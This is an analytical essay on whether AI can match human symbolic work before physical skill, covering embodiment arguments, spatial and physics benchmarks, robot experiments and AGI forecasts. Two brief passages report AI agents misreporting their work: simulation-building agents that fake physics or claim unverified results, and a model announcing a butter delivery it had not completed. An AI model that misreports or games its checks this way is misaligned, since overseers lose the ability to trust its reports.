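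No current system comes close to passing either test. The best published score on the Remote Labor Index is far below human level, and the runner-up in the latest BEHAVIOR contest failed more than half its runs even in simulation.

A rule like this is useful for settling a claim, but people learn much less from a date for AGI than from the measurements behind it. If the trend that Mertens and colleagues found continues, the best models would reach 90 per cent success on tasks of an hour and a half around 2029, and 99 per cent around 2036. Two forecasters who agreed on every data point could therefore give dates seven years apart if they chose different pass marks. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus have to choose particular tests in advance so that their questions have an answer, and the resulting date applies only to those tests.

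A profile avoids this by reporting coverage separately for each group of tasks at 50, 90 and 99 per cent reliability, alongside the results for skilled people, the cost, and the amount of human help. It is harder to put in a headline, but readers can use the parts they need. A publisher who checks every page may be satisfied with a system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A hospital considering a surgical robot needs to know how often it injures a bile duct, which an overall score that includes translation and tax returns would not show.

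## Can a machine match all human thinking without physical skill?

A machine can probably match all human thinking without physical skill, although nobody has shown it. Partial AGI makes sense as a separate stage only if a system can learn to do every symbolic task without also learning to handle objects as well as people do. Philosophers and roboticists have long doubted that one can. They have good reasons to think that text alone leaves out something useful, but a machine could probably get most of what is missing from images, measurements and people's reports.

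### Three claims about bodies and minds

People who say that intelligence needs a body may mean any of these:

- A mind must have a body. On this view, software without one doesn't really think, whatever it produces.
- A mind must have learned through a body, though it might later manage without one. A surgeon who becomes paralysed can still think about surgery.
- Some symbolic tasks require knowledge that people have so far gained only by handling things, such as how a bolt feels just before it snaps.

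Partial AGI is defined only by what a system can do. A bodiless system that drafted contracts as well as a good lawyer would meet the standard for that task, even if it understood none of them. The claim that a mind must have a body therefore matters here only if lacking a body would make software worse at some tasks.

The claim about learning is more serious, because if it is true, partial AGI can't arrive until robots can learn from experience. The claim about knowledge is more modest, but even if it is true of only a few tasks, a system without physical skill couldn't do *all* symbolic ones.

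Even so, physical experience is different from physical skill. A system might learn how bolts behave from force sensors on mechanics' spanners and still be unable to control a robot hand. Partial AGI would disappear as a separate stage only if supplying the missing knowledge required giving the machine a skilled human's dexterity too.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unknown characters. Someone who already speaks another language might make progress, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, because they know roughly what people write about. Someone with no first language never could, Harnad says, even with access to all of Chinese literature. He thinks a computer that only manipulates symbols is in this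 position, and that its words mean something only to the people who read them.

His solution begins with the senses. A learner sees many horses, picks out the features that distinguish them from donkeys and stones, and attaches the name "horse". The learner does the same for stripes. If someone then explains that a zebra is a horse with stripes, the learner can recognise a zebra the first time one appears. So only a basic vocabulary needs a direct connection to the world, because descriptions built from it inherit that connection.

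This is a weaker objection to partial AGI than it first appears. Harnad says in a note that, strictly speaking, the problem concerns models of the human mind, not AI in general. If symbols alone produce the desired performance, he sees no reason to demand that they also have meaning for the machine. He suspected, though, that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. Language models have since learned from text in much the way he described, and they can do many symbolic tasks despite whatever they lack.

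Harnad's remedy also requires vision more than motor skill. He leaves motor skill out of his account, though he expects the same ideas to extend to it. He suggests that a neural network could learn to connect images with names, and developers now do something similar when they train models on captioned pictures. He does propose a "Total Turing Test", in which a machine must handle objects as well as talk about them, but that is closer to a test of full AGI.

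### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that AI researchers had misunderstood expertise. A learner driver may follow a rule such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it. Dreyfus called this fluent action skilled coping, and argued from the 1970s onwards that much of intelligence depends on it. If experts don't follow rules, programmers can't make a machine expert by writing the rules down.

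That was a good criticism of the AI of his day, but modern neural networks also learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. Dreyfus replied that a network would generalise as we do only if it shared our bodies and needs, because these determine which similarities matter to us. A stool and a tree stump look different but are alike to someone who wants to sit down. But models trained on human writing seem to have picked up many such similarities from the text, since people with bodies wrote it.

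Roboticists made a related argument based on the machines they built. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system must connect its representations to the physical world through sensors and motors, not typed input and output. He thought a robot connected this way would need few internal symbols, because "the world is its own best model" and the robot can look at it again.

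Rodney Brooks's robot Allen had sonar and three layers of control. The lowest treated each echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger when the obstacle was closer. The next made it wander in a new direction every ten seconds or so, and the third sent it towards distant places. Together, the layers made its behaviour look purposeful, although the program contained no map of the room.

Brooks also considered an objection that supports partial AGI: evolution moved quickly once symbols existed, so perhaps engineers could skip the earlier stages and start with symbols. He replied that robots built around symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That result is relevant to moving through a room, but it is little evidence about translating a contract. The title "Elephants Don't Play Chess" has the same limitation, because an animal that is intelligent without playing chess doesn't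 show that a chess player needs that animal's abilities.

The dispute was already explicit at the time. Kirsh's *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, an essay revised in 1990, lists as one of the field's basic assumptions that researchers can study cognition apart from the body and without solving the grounding problem. Anyone who expects partial AGI makes a stronger version of this assumption.

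### Does a network router have a body?

Recent calls for "embodied AI" often define a body very broadly. In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that language models can't reach AGI by growing larger, because they learn from fixed datasets and don't discover the results of their own actions. But the paper counts as embodied anything that senses, affects and learns from its surroundings, including a router that adapts to network traffic. It also suggests that future personal assistants based on language models could be embodied "within a symbolic realm".

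By that definition, an office assistant that sent emails and learned from the replies would have a body. Embodiment in this sense is no obstacle to partial AGI. Learning from consequences is a separate requirement, which software might meet by working on software.

The paper's main experimental evidence is a 1963 study in which Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around so that both saw much the same things. Only the walking kitten developed normally. However, the experimenters tested abilities that use sight to guide movement, such as putting out the paws before reaching a surface and avoiding a steep drop, and the passengers acquired these after about two days of moving freely. The experiment is good evidence that practice matters for physical skill, but it didn't test reasoning.

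Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, concede that many individual abilities don't need a body, but argue that general intelligence does, partly because good plans depend on physical limits. A route is no use to a robot that is too tall for a doorway or too heavy for the floor. That is true, but an engineer can check both limits from a drawing and the robot's weight, without physically testing the route.

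Their other example, deciding whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, is harder to dismiss. Any explanation of how we decide eventually depends on somebody having eaten bananas of a similar colour. But that person can tell everyone else what they learned, just as most of us know that certain mushrooms are poisonous without having tried them.

Much of Tan and Jaiswal's case concerns what would convince people. They expect most careful researchers not to call a system AGI until it has controlled a robot successfully for a long time in ordinary, unpredictable places. They may well be right, particularly for anyone who thinks AGI should include physical work, but a machine could do a task before experts agreed to call it general.

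### Yann LeCun and the house cat

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has been the best-known critic of language models in 2026. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised more than a billion dollars to build a different kind of AI. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he called current systems "completely helpless" in the physical world. He has often said that no robot understands that world as well as a house cat, and he made the comparison with a rat in a BBC interview described in DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”*.

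LeCun wants machines to have a "world model", which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. The machine can then compare actions in advance and choose a sequence that leads to its goal. Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs also builds such models, writes in an essay quoted by Fortune (2026) that language models learn patterns in text, while world models learn how light falls and how objects respond to force.

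Predicting video is much harder than predicting text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word, because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can do this for every possible next frame. LeCun's solution, described in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), is to train one network to summarise what the camera sees and another to predict the next summary. The summary can drop details that nobody could predict, just as a physicist ignores individual molecules when working out the pressure of a gas.

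LeCun illustrated the idea to the BBC by balancing a pen on its tip. A child knows it will fall but not in which direction. According to DCNews, LeCun said a language model would try to give a single answer and would probably be wrong. This is a weak criticism of language models, since they assign probabilities to many continuations and can write that the direction is unpredictable. It is a stronger criticism of a system that has to draw the falling pen.

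The comparison with a cat is strong evidence that full AGI is some way off. It has little bearing on partial AGI, because cats can't do symbolic work, and LeCun agrees that language models are very good at programming, mathematics and writing. In a paper with LeCun, Goldfeder and colleagues similarly use the coffee test as a reminder that language alone isn't enough for intelligence. But making coffee is a physical task, so failing at it can't show that a machine will fail at symbolic ones.

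One of LeCun's arguments does apply to symbolic work. He says that developers have to train language models on the questions people are likely to ask, which always leaves out some unusual ones. On these, a system that seemed clever can fail at something basic. If he is right, more training examples will keep raising average scores without ever covering all symbolic tasks, and planning in new situations might require a world model.

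A world model doesn't necessarily need a robot, however. LeCun describes babies learning by acting, as when eight-month-olds throw toys from a highchair to check that everything falls. But he also points out that astronomers predict where the planets will be without being able to move them. Tan and Jaiswal noticed that his earlier papers on world models hardly mention embodiment. LeCun's main complaint is about the data that machines learn from, which a company could change without building a robotic hand.

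At a conference in Paris covered by Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, LeCun argued that a young child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. He has often made the comparison in bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly two megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

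Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, come to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, or half as much. But bytes are a poor measure of learning, because one moment of vision looks much like the next. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data, yet they learn to speak and reason.

### People who cannot see or move

Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked people blind from birth about the colours of things. The blind participants agreed less than sighted people about which colour a particular object has, but the two groups gave similar answers about how colour works. Both expected two lemons or two stop signs to be more likely than two cars to share a colour, and both extended this reasoning to invented objects on an imaginary island. So the blind participants understood why some kinds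 of object have a consistent colour, and had not just memorised a list of facts.

People with severe movement disorders provide a closer test of whether thinking needs physical skill. Spinal muscular atrophy weakens the muscles from early childhood, and many people with it never walk. Von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 young people with the disease and found intelligence in the normal range (*Intelligence and cognitive function in children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy*, 2002). This makes it very unlikely that reasoning depends on being able to climb, throw or use tools well.

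All of these people still have bodies. A blind person handles lemons and walks around cars. Someone with spinal muscular atrophy can see and feel, can usually move their eyes and often their fingers, and can ask another person to pick something up. All of them also have brains that evolved to control bodies, so some of what other children learn by moving might be partly built in. These examples show that people can do without one source of experience when they have others. No human case can show what happens when every source is missing, because such a person couldn't learn a language or answer a question.

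These examples are therefore strong evidence against the idea that thinking requires dexterity, but only weak evidence against the idea that it requires some contact with the world. The question of dexterity matters more for partial AGI, because the definition of partial AGI doesn't rule out cameras, microphones or sensor readings.

### What models miss about things they have never touched

Language models are a more extreme case than any person, because some were trained only on text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models rated about 4,400 words. Some ratings were abstract, such as how pleasant a word is. Others concerned the senses, or how much a person uses their hands or feet when dealing with what the word names. The models' ratings matched people's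 best on the abstract ratings, less well on the senses and worst on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people's visual ratings.

Supporters of embodiment would predict this pattern, and it is some of the best evidence that text leaves out physical knowledge. But pictures filled part of the gap, and a poor match on ratings doesn't show that a model will fail at any real task. A botanist, for example, can describe a flower accurately even if she disagrees with other people about how much the hands are involved in experiencing it.

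Tests of spatial and physical reasoning are closer to real tasks. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on videos of rooms, with questions such as how far apart two objects are or which way to turn to reach a door. *PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) covers the properties and motion of objects in images and videos. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen.

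| Test | People | Models when the test appeared |
|---|---|---|
| *Thinking in Space* | 79% | 45% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| *PhysBench* | 96% | 49% (GPT-4o) |
| *IntPhys 2* | Nearly 100% | Mostly about 50%, the same as guessing |

These are large gaps on questions that most people find easy. They count against partial AGI as well as full AGI, because answering a question about a video is a symbolic task. But the models are all from 2025 or earlier, and several generations have followed, so current systems may do much better.

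Scores on the room test rose quickly. In late 2025 an overlapping group of researchers trained a fairly small model, Cambrian-S, on 590,000 questions about space, and it scored about 67 per cent. Some of that gain probably came from training on the same kinds of question, and the model still struggled with videos lasting hours. But it was trained on images and videos of real and simulated rooms, without having to pick up any objects.

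Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, found something similar for physics in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They trained a network to predict summaries of the hidden parts of ordinary videos, rather than the pixels. It distinguished possible from impossible events 98 per cent of the time on an older, simpler version of the IntPhys test, and training on just a week of video was enough to do better than guessing. This kind of model failed on the harder scenes in *IntPhys 2* too, so watching has not yet produced anything like a child's understanding. Still, these results suggest that machines can get at least part of that understanding without hands.

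### Writing a repair manual for an unfamiliar machine

A repair manual is a symbolic product, but much of its content is about physical work. Suppose a company gives a system the complete drawings and parts list for a new pump and asks for instructions on replacing a seal. Much of the physical knowledge this requires is geometry. A mechanic using an ordinary open-ended spanner on a six-sided bolt has to swing it 60 degrees before refitting it, or 30 if turning it over between swings helps. The system can check the drawings to see whether there is enough room for that. It can also work out that the pipe must come off before the cover.

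The drawings don't show that the seal sticks to its housing after five years of heat, or that a plastic clip usually breaks if someone pulls it from the left. A human technical writer wouldn't know this from the drawings either. She would take a pump apart, watch a mechanic do it, or read complaints from people who had tried. If the job includes opening the pump, it is a mixed task and falls outside partial AGI. But if the company supplies photographs, force readings and service records, a system can, at least in principle, use them as well as she can.

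A fair experiment would give the same files to the system and to a writer with years of hands-on mechanical experience, and let neither touch the pump. Mechanics who had never seen the pump would then follow each manual, while researchers counted the broken parts and the steps where the mechanics got stuck. If the writer's manuals were consistently better, her hands-on experience would be a plausible reason. Adding writers who knew machines only from documents would test that explanation. If giving the system more photographs and repair records closed the gap, the missing knowledge would be something that people can pass on.

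### Planning a laboratory procedure

The evidence about laboratory work is better. The sociologist Harry Collins studied groups trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s and found that none succeeded using published papers alone. They needed to visit or talk to someone who had already built one. For example, some of the wires had to be short, but the successful builders hadn't realized this was important enough to mention.

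This is often "tacit" knowledge, which people have but don't state. Some tacit knowledge may be impossible to put into words, such as the exact feel of a good grip. But anybody could write down the length of a wire once someone noticed that it mattered. A planner needs knowledge that can be written down much more than knowledge that can't, since somebody else will hold the instruments.

Language models already have much of this practical knowledge. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) tested expert virologists and models on working out what had gone wrong in laboratory experiments, often from a photograph. The questions were meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. Experts with internet access averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent. The model outscored most of the experts without any hands-on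 laboratory experience, but each question supplied the relevant observations, and a working scientist has to decide what to observe.

Models can also improve a plan by learning from experiments that people carry out. In December 2025 OpenAI and the startup Red Queen Bio reported that GPT-5 had made a common method of joining and copying DNA 79 times more efficient. The model proposed changes, scientists tested them, and the model used the results to propose more, which is the division of labour that partial AGI implies. The companies ran the study themselves and it covered only one procedure, so it doesn't show that a model could plan every kind of experiment.

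It also means the planner can work only as fast as the laboratory. If nobody yet knows that the wires must be short, a system can't learn this by reading, and without hands it has to ask someone to build the laser again.

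## How soon would physical competence follow?

Nobody knows how long machines would stay at partial AGI, and none of the best-known forecasts measures it. It probably depends on how partial AGI comes about. A system that learned new skills as quickly as people do might pick up most ordinary manual work within a few years, using robots not much better than today's. A system that had mastered symbolic work only by training on vast amounts of text and code could take a decade or more, because there is no comparable record of physical work.

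### Learning to use a borrowed robot

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gives a simple argument that physical competence would follow soon. He says that after a few hours' practice, adults can do all sorts of things with a cheap, makeshift, remote-controlled robot. The robot doesn't improve during those hours, so the person must be supplying the skill it lacked. A machine that learns as people do could supply that skill too, without anyone first having to record thousands of years of robot data.

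People can do useful work by teleoperating robots, such as folding towels with hands that are just two flat fingers. But when experienced operators tried folding shirts with unfamiliar industrial arms, they did much worse than a person with bare hands. Teleoperation shows what a capable mind can do with existing hardware, which is less than full AGI requires. A robot that worked as well on its own as it does under its best operator could carry boxes, tidy rooms and load dishwashers, but it would be too clumsy to match a skilled cook.

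The "few hours" are also a little misleading, because someone who picks up the controls already knows how heavy a full kettle is and how a wet towel moves when it slides off a rail. Those who expect a long interval would say that the practice comes after 20 years of learning how objects behave. Byrnes's side can reply that a machine might learn most of this from video and text, as people with severe movement disorders learn much of it by watching and asking.

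The most important premise is that the AI learns as people do. Byrnes builds this into his definition of AGI, which must be able to found companies, learn new skills and use unfamiliar robots after very little practice. He doesn't expect today's language models to meet this definition, and thinks it will take a different kind of AI. Most of his conclusion follows from the definition. But partial AGI only has to match skilled humans at symbolic tasks, so it is less clear that it must learn so fast.

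Some symbolic tasks consist largely of fast learning. A new employee has a week to master the company's own software, and a game tester plays games that nobody has seen before. Video games are symbolic tasks because the player takes in pictures and sends out button presses, but many require quick, continuous control of a moving body. A system that could learn any new crane or flight simulator in an afternoon would already have much of what a teleoperator learns.

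On the other hand, a developer could get a system to do nearly every symbolic task on a fixed list by training it on each one in advance. That system might pass any reasonable test for partial AGI and still need thousands of recordings to learn a physical task such as wringing out a cloth.

The length of the interval between partial and full AGI depends partly on when partial AGI arrives. If fast learning is the last capability needed for partial AGI, partial AGI comes late and full AGI follows soon after, but if companies reach partial AGI without fast learning, it comes earlier and the interval is longer. Someone who expects partial AGI next year, from systems much like today's, therefore has more reason than most people to expect a long interval.

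### What could automated researchers speed up?

The interval could also be short without fast learning. A partial AGI would match skilled people at every symbolic part of robotics research, including writing control software, designing grippers, building simulators and working out why a robot dropped a plate. A company could run thousands of copies day and night. If the main obstacle to better robots is a shortage of good ideas and software, robots should then improve much faster than they do now.

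An early version of this already exists. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) used coding agents (AI systems that write and run their own programs) to build simulations for robots to practise in. They used US data on jobs, pay and daily life to choose 120 groups of physical actions worth simulating, and have built simulations for 25 of them. One group, "tighten", covers 529 actions, from driving screws to threading spark plugs.

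For each simulation, one agent researches how people do the activity, writes the code and collects evidence that the result behaves realistically. Four other agents check the work over three rounds, and one of them tries to break it. In the wine-pouring simulation, air inside the bottle makes it glug, and the bottle empties at the same rate as a real one. Such realism matters for the interval because poor simulation of liquids, cloth and contact is one of the main reasons robots learn slowly.

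The agents needed checking because they might otherwise replace missing physics with an animation, adjust numbers until the scene looked right, or report behaviour they had never verified. An automated researcher that can reach false conclusions about physics needs real measurements to correct it, and those take time. Richer simulations have not yet produced capable robots either. The best general-purpose models failed all 25 test tasks, averaging 0.06 out of 1, although the best one reached 32 per cent on an easier set.

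Agents have begun to run physical experiments as well. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes ENPIRE, a system in which coding agents have a real robot attempt a task, check the result, reset the scene and revise the software. This automates the work of the researcher standing next to the robot, but the robot's physical speed still limits how quickly it can make each attempt.

How much automated research would help depends on how much of a project consists of waiting for physical things to happen. Suppose a project would take human researchers *T* years, a share *s* of that time goes on physical trials and building hardware, and AI does everything else *k* times faster. The project then takes

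*T* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*) years.

AI that works 100 times faster than people would shorten only the symbolic part of a ten-year project. If physical work takes up half of the ten years, the project still takes about five years, and making the AI ten times faster again would save only another 16 days. If physical work takes up a tenth of the ten years, the project takes 13 months.

People who expect a short interval believe that *s* is small, or that good simulators and more robots would make it small. Nobody seems to have measured *s*, and it probably varies widely between projects.

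### Trials, factories and rare failures

The argument for a long interval starts with the slowness of physical trials. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much easier trials help. It tested coding agents controlling simulated robots in two main settings. In one, the agent has only the robot's sensors and usually can't start again after a mistake, as with a real robot. In the other, it can read everything in the simulator and reset the scene without limit. The researchers then gave the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, some of the second setting's advantages separately, on 391 hard tasks.

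| What GPT-6 Astra could use | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The robot's sensors | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% |
| Sensors, exact states and resets | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

Unlimited retries helped more than perfect knowledge of where everything was. The difference was greatest at steps that need precision, such as fitting parts together, where knowing the exact positions hardly helped. Most successes with resets came in attempts that began from a saved state, which let the agent repeat the hard part without redoing the rest. A real workshop has no saved states, and someone who glues a part on crooked has to get a new one.

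These results come from single attempts in simulation, so the exact percentages don't carry over to real robots. But they suggest that a system as good at programming as today's best would perform much worse if its mistakes had consequences.

A company can make up for slow trials by running many robots at once, but manufacturers must build those robots first. Suppose they could make 10,000 suitable robots a year and the economy needed 10 million a year. Output would have to double about ten times, which would take ten years if it doubled every year and five years if it doubled every six months. Robots could help build more robots, but only once they were good at factory work.

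Full AGI doesn't strictly require mass production. A few hundred robots could show that machines match skilled people at physical tasks, even if most households had to wait years to buy one. The number of robots matters more for how soon the public notices, but it also affects the date of full AGI indirectly, because a small fleet takes a long time to reveal rare failures.

A hundred household robots working four hours a day would take about two years to reach the 300,000 injury-free hours needed to show that they injure someone less than once in 100,000 hours. If someone got hurt, the engineers would change the software and start counting again, and five rounds would take ten years. Ten thousand robots would finish each round in about a week, but no responsible company would put that many unproven robots into homes. Waymo's cars were still driving into closed construction zones after more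 than 270 million miles, despite a recall meant to stop it.

AI systems currently fail in ways that people don't, which is a good reason to test a household robot for longer than a human cleaner. Families trust a new cleaner without 300,000 hours of testing because they know roughly how people behave and which mistakes they make. A robot with a human-like understanding of the world might earn some of the same trust and need less testing.

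The two sides could agree on nearly all of this and still disagree about how long physical competence would take to follow. Those who expect a short interval argue that an AI wouldn't need a huge number of trials for each physical skill, since people learn new skills without them. Those who expect a long one reply that an AI could match people at symbolic work without learning as fast as they do.

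### Do better language models make better robots?

If general progress in language models carries over to robots, much of the work on physical competence will be done before partial AGI arrives, and full AGI will follow sooner. Several experiments since 2025 have tested whether it does carry over.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a contest held that August. The company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Anthropic's Claude models. The teams first used the manufacturer's controller, then connected their own computers to the robot's sensors and wrote a program to steer it, and finally tried to make it find and bring back the ball by itself.

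The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Most of its advantage came from working out how to connect to the robot, which the other team managed only after the organisers gave it a hint. Neither robot fetched the ball on its own. The experiment had only one team on each side and lasted a single day, so it is weak evidence of how large the advantage is.

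In a follow-up experiment reported in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the computer-based tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, with a researcher present only to plug in the laptop, enter the first prompt and approve its actions. The model took less than ten minutes to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed. Those tasks had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361. In 2025 the best Claude model could not connect to the robot on its own, and Anthropic says it made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills in between.

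But Opus 4.7 failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but with too little control. The robot was capable of the task, since people had managed it with the handheld controller after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that did it. In ten months the symbolic part of the job had become almost instant, but the model still hadn't managed the part that depended on nudging a rolling object. Someone who expects a long interval would predict roughly this, although Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely finish the job with more time and better supporting software.

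Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings, designed a test that needs no dexterity. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arms, and asked them to help deliver butter in an office. The models chose high-level actions such as driving forward, taking a photograph, going to a point on the map or messaging someone. The six tasks included finding the packages, guessing which one held the butter, and planning a route in short stages. Each model attempted each task five times.

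Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, succeeding 40 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 30 per cent for GPT-5. Three people who controlled the same robot through a web page averaged 95 per cent, although nobody had told them about the tasks or the layout of the building. These results support Byrnes's claim that people adapt quickly to an unfamiliar robot, and show that the language models of 2025 didn't adapt in the same way.

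The models failed mostly through poor judgement. In one test the customer had left the marked spot, and the robot should have noticed and asked where they were. Every model failed all five times, and the people never failed. In another, Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and went back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have picked it up. A system would have to overcome such problems to match people at symbolic work, so this part of the gap may close before the interval begins.

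*Butter-Bench* also included Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for robotics. It scored 27 per cent, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues take this as a sign that such training doesn't greatly improve practical intelligence. But the difference is four successes out of 30, which could easily be luck, and Gemini ER may be based on a smaller model.

### When models write the robot's code

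A language model can write a program to control a robot's movements instead of choosing each one itself. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one robot arm to the other. Programs written by human experts succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time. No model matched that with a program written in a single attempt, but newer models did better than older ones.

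The comparison favours the experts, who could debug their programs until they worked. More importantly, the models relied on human engineering. They did best when they could call ready-made functions for whole actions, and worse when they had to combine basic ones, such as a function that calculates the joint angles for reaching a point. If a robot succeeds because an engineer has already solved the hard part, a better language model will not take it far beyond the tasks engineers have prepared for.

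The models did better when they could see error messages and try again. Showing them raw camera images between attempts hurt their performance, but a written description of what had changed in the scene improved it. Fu and colleagues combined the useful methods in a system that, without extra training, came close to the experts on several tasks, including some on real robots.

By November 2026 the models were newer and the tasks much harder. On the 456 tasks that Wang and colleagues report, with only the robot's sensors to go by, GPT-6 Astra completed 34 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 25 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 24 per cent. Google's lighter Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 6 per cent, and the other four models between 2 and 10. So stronger language models do control robots much better. (The researchers had removed the tasks that they judged easy or that another OpenAI model could do, so 34 per cent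 is not the share of all robot tasks that Astra can manage.)

Unlike the physical world, the simulation normally pauses while the agent thinks. On 54 tasks involving moving objects or opponents, Astra completed 23 with these pauses and 17 when the simulation kept running. Claude Opus 5.5's total fell from 10 to 4.

A simulated soccer match between humanoid robots shows a way around this. When the agents had a graphics chip, a training library and copies of the match to practise in, most of them trained a separate neural network to control the robots, and four of 20 attempts won. When they had to write the movements by hand, they lost or drew all 20. A slow language model can therefore produce a fast controller, much as an engineer does. However, the match took place in the same simulator as the practice, so the controllers weren't tested on a real floor or with a real ball.

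Together, these experiments support a shorter interval for work that is difficult mainly because it requires understanding, connecting and planning, such as sending a wheeled robot around a hospital. They provide much weaker evidence that a better language model will learn to fit a part into a tight hole.

### What the forecasts ask

The forecasting site Metaculus has two popular questions about AGI, and only one includes a physical test. The table gives the criteria for both. The weaker question's criteria come from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the stronger one's come from a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Longterm Wiki also lists the pass marks for the last two academic tests.

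| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Academic tests | 90% on puzzles about ambiguous sentences; beat three quarters of students in SAT mathematics | An average of 90% on questions from many fields, with at least 75% in each; 90% on coding problems at the first attempt |
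| Learning | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from instructions |
| Median, 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Median, 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The gap between the two forecast dates was about 50 months in July and about 38 by Metaculus' October figures. Robotics may not account for all of it, because the stronger question also includes a much harder conversation test and a coding test. If a machine had learned to build the car but judges could still tell it from a human, the remaining wait for the stronger milestone would have nothing to do with robotics.

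The two questions don't mark the beginning and end of the interval either. A system could be "weakly general" without being able to draft a contract, and "general" without being able to make a bed. The model-car test requires only one successful assembly, so it doesn't measure reliability. The difference between the two medians is also not the same as the median wait that forecasters expect. On a third question, about 360 forecasters gave a median of 28 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Combined with the other two medians, this would mean that superintelligence arrives ten months before a machine can pass the model-car test. Different groups answered the three questions, and they clearly weren't working from a single timeline.

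The dates also change a lot. An earlier report by The Decoder gave the median for the weaker question as January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year before. That date has passed, and the question is still open. Between July and October 2026, the median for the stronger question moved forward by almost two years, more than half of the gap that remained.

Expert panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. LEAP counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of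 human labour.

This is fairly close to partial AGI, though it leaves out unpaid work. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047. LEAP asked about robotics in a separate round, so these dates don't include time for robots to catch up.

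The experts' date for AGI without robots is about 20 years later than the Metaculus date for AI that can assemble a model car. These dates depend far more on who answers and how high the standard is than on whether the question includes physical work.

The largest published gap comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median date by which machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047. The median for fully automating every *occupation* was 2116, 69 years later. Robotics does not explain the gap, because both questions include physical work such as plumbing and surgery.

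In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the gap differently, saying that the later date requires machines to be in use as well as capable. The survey's wording doesn't support this, because respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task more cheaply could do every job too, and the two dates should be nearly the same.

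The gap is more likely to come from the way people think about the two questions. They may think of a list of separate problems when asked about "every task", and of actual nurses and judges and everything they do in a day when asked about "every occupation". Sarma and colleagues note that framing the same definition differently can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. That wouldn't explain all 69 years, but an effect that large is a reason not to read much into any difference between two such questions. The answers have also shifted quickly. In the previous survey, a year earlier, the medians were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

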